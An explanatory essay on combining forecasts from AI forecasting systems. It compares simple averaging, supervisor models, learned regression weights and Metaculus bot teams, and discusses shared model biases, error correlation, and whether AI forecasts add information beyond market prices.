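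Averaging is the right response to this kind of disagreement because the average of many runs will be close to 70%. It can be a mistake when the runs have found different evidence, and the analyst can't tell from the probabilities alone which kind of disagreement it is.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that deals with both kinds. Several copies of a model research each question separately, each choosing its own searches. Single runs were unstable, because one might miss a key article and another might settle on the wrong base rate. The plain average of the runs was much better and hard to beat. When a language model read all the forecasts and merged them, the result was substantially less accurate than the average, because the model gave too much weight to outliers.

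They did better by giving the last model a narrower task. This "supervisor" looks for points on which the runs disagree and searches for facts that could settle them, such as a base rate or evidence for a claim that appears in only one run. It then produces the final forecast. Some of the improvement may come from the extra searching, which can turn up evidence that none of the runs had, rather than from better pooling.

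Even a single model's forecasts may not be coherent. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge towards 50%, sometimes giving 60% to an event whose chance is 85%. Suppose ten candidates are equally likely to win an election, and a model asked about each one separately hedges from 10% to 20%. Its ten forecasts add up to 200%. Asking for the probabilities that one candidate wins and loses wouldn't expose the incoherence, because 20% and 80% add up to 100%. Alur and colleagues correct the hedging by extremising the final forecast.

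### Pooling different models

Different models may offer more independent opinions than repeated runs of one model. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models 254 yes-or-no questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The models ranged from small ones that run on a personal computer to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and none could search the internet.

Some of the questions had resolved before the models' training data ended, so a model could have memorised the answer. On the original 208 questions, the pooled small models' average Brier score was 36% worse than the large models'. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended, it was only 9% worse. The table covers those 94. The two learned pools take their weights from 160 earlier questions.

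| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Median of the 15 models | 0.343 |
| Average of the 15 models | 0.313 |
| Learned pool, neural network | 0.264 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Learned pool, logistic regression | 0.241 |

Logistic regression adds up the forecasts with learned weights and converts the total into a probability. It beat the average by a wide margin, but it barely beat someone who always says 50%. Most of its advantage over the average came from avoiding confident mistakes. Douven also found a formula that uses only two models. It subtracts the Claude Haiku forecast from the Gemini Pro forecast and puts the difference through a logistic curve. This scored 0.243, although it can never give a probability below 27% or above 73%. (The data used to find the formula included 48 of the 94 test questions, which may have helped it.)

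The regression extracted some information that the equally weighted average lost. If we pick one statement that turned out true and one that turned out false, the regression gives the true one the higher probability 63% of the time. The average does so 50% of the time, no better than chance.

Nine of the regression's 15 weights are negative, so a higher forecast from one of those models lowers the pooled forecast. A negative weight can make sense when two models share a bias and one of them adds little other information, because subtracting that model's forecast helps to cancel the other's bias. But an analyst would be rash to copy these weights, because they come from questions that some of the models may have memorised, and the regression beat the average on only 46 of the 94 test questions.

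Douven's results also show that it is risky to use an extremising exponent fitted to a different system. Bridgewater's system, which searches the news, gave forecasts that were too close to 50% and needed extremising. Douven's models answered from memory about events after their training, and their average would have scored better if it had been closer to 50%.

Averaging helps most when the models make different errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested three models from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect a single forecaster with some noise. By the formula in the previous section, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are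 equivalent to only 1.2 independent ones.

This measure probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose half of all events happen, and two people who know nothing about them each toss a coin to choose between 30% and 70%. Their forecasts are unrelated, yet their errors have a correlation of 0.86, because both are too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. Ruth and Tom, whose evidence about their 200 drugs is entirely separate, have errors with a correlation of 0.36. The correlation is zero in both examples if we calculate it separately for events that happen and events that don't, so this is a better test of whether forecasters share mistakes.

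Spiro has stronger evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points on average. Their equal-weight average was therefore 11 points too high, and no linear pool of the three could have brought the bias below 7 points. Hedging towards 50% may explain part of the bias, since most Metaculus questions resolve "no".

Learned weights look more promising in a larger study. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared 70 AI forecasters from ForecastBench, each a model with a particular prompt and information. They formed 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 shared questions, and tested whether pooling two weaker forecasters could match the best one in the group. When the weights were learned from other questions, at least one weaker pair matched or beat the best forecaster in 11 groups, and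 came within 5% of its Brier score in all 16.

Each group contained about 70 weaker pairs on average. The result therefore shows that a good pair usually exists, but an analyst who has to choose one in advance may do less well. Peng and colleagues also found that adding more models didn't consistently help.

### Ten bots or all 274?

Metaculus's comparison with professionals gives the clearest example of a pool that gets worse as it grows. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the professional team's. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column shows the probability that a bot team with that score would have given the actual outcome if the professionals had given it 70%.

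| Bot team | Season | Score | Equivalent to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten best | Spring 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
| Best bot alone | Spring 2026 | −4.51 | 66.9% |
| Ten best | Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Ten best | Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |
| All 274 | Summer 2026 | −12.08 | 62.0% |

Wilson's p-value of 0.935 implies that the summer score for the ten best bots has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the team could be somewhat better or worse than the professionals. But Wilson also found that every team of 30 or more bots did worse than the team of ten.

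In the spring of 2026, Metaculus ranked the bots on questions that the professionals didn't answer, put the top ten on a team, and compared that team with the professionals on 99 other questions. This kept bots from getting onto the team through lucky guesses on the questions used for the comparison. The team's forecast gave each bot equal weight. It was the median of the bots' forecasts for yes-or-no questions and the average of their probability distributions for numerical ones.

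If the bots were exchangeable, adding more of them should not make an average worse. The average of eleven forecasts is also the average of the eleven ten-bot averages we get by leaving out one bot at a time. An average never has a worse Brier score than the mean score of the forecasts that go into it, so eleven exchangeable bots should do at least as well as ten. The median has no such guarantee, but exchangeable bots would be very unlikely to produce a decline as large as the one in the table.

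The bots aren't exchangeable, because Metaculus adds them in order of past performance and each new one tends to be weaker. The median protects a team against a few bad forecasts, but not against a bad majority. Suppose 10 good bots give an event 90% and 20 weaker ones give it 60%. The average is 70%, but the median is 60% whatever the good bots forecast.

Many of the weaker bots also resemble each other. More than a third of the spring entrants were Metaculus's own bots, which shared one prompt, and eleven of them used the same model with different search tools. Only one of Metaculus's bots reached the top 20. Giving every bot an equal vote gave this group a lot of influence simply because it was so large.

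So the result is evidence against weighting every available bot equally, but not against weighting a chosen few equally. Picking ten of the 274 bots is itself a very unequal weighting, since the other 264 get a weight of zero. There was little basis for weighting the top ten unequally. Their average scores on Metaculus's leaderboard in the spring ranged from 13.2 to 18.9, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide, so the data were good enough to separate good bots from bad ones but not to rank the good ones.

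The best size for a team is also uncertain. Metaculus found that spring teams of two to ten bots all scored around −2. A team of four scored highest, but the differences were within the noise. The gains may have been so small partly because many bots already pool several forecasts. Metaculus's own bots combine five forecasts from one model, and the best open-source entrant took the median of forecasts from several models.

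It would also be difficult to choose such a team in advance. Metaculus ranked the bots on questions from the same season, so nobody could know which ten to choose until those questions resolved. Someone who needs a forecast today has to choose based on last season's results, and developers may have changed their bots since then.

### When is agreement evidence?

When five systems each give an event a 70% chance, the correct combined forecast is 70% if they all copied the same market price, but 98.6% if the prior is 50% and each has separate evidence.

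Real systems are somewhere in between, and the best ones may have more in common than their names suggest. In Metaculus's spring survey of outside developers, the ten most successful respondents had all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model, and nine had used GPT-5.4. Their prompts and searches differed, but an error from GPT-5.4's training could have affected nearly all of them.

Systems also agree more as they become more accurate, because good forecasters converge on the same answer. Peng and colleagues cite research showing that more accurate language models give forecasts closer to those of human crowds. High agreement therefore doesn't prove copying or shared mistakes.

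The most direct check is to count how often events happened when all five systems gave them a probability of about 70%, as with the drugs that Ruth and Tom both rated at 60%. The analyst needs a new count whenever developers switch to a new model or start using the same news source.

An AI system can often forecast well by copying a market price. On Douven's original 208 questions, the average of the models had a Brier score of 0.266, while the market price in August 2025, when the newest models' training data ended, scored 0.132. About three quarters of the questions had resolved by then, so their prices included late news. Even so, a system could have halved its score by repeating the price without doing any research.

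An analyst can test whether a system adds anything to the market price by mixing its forecasts with the price and checking whether the mixture is more accurate than the price alone. If the system only copied the price, the score would not change. Alur and colleagues ran this test on 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets. Their system was slightly less accurate than the market, but the mixture was more accurate than either, so the system had information or judgment that the price did not reflect.

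A system's disagreements with the market can therefore be more useful than its agreements. The forecasting company FutureSearch bets real money when its system's forecast differs from the price on Kalshi, a prediction market. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch's $100,000 portfolio grew by 6% between June and September 2026, which is encouraging but could easily be luck.
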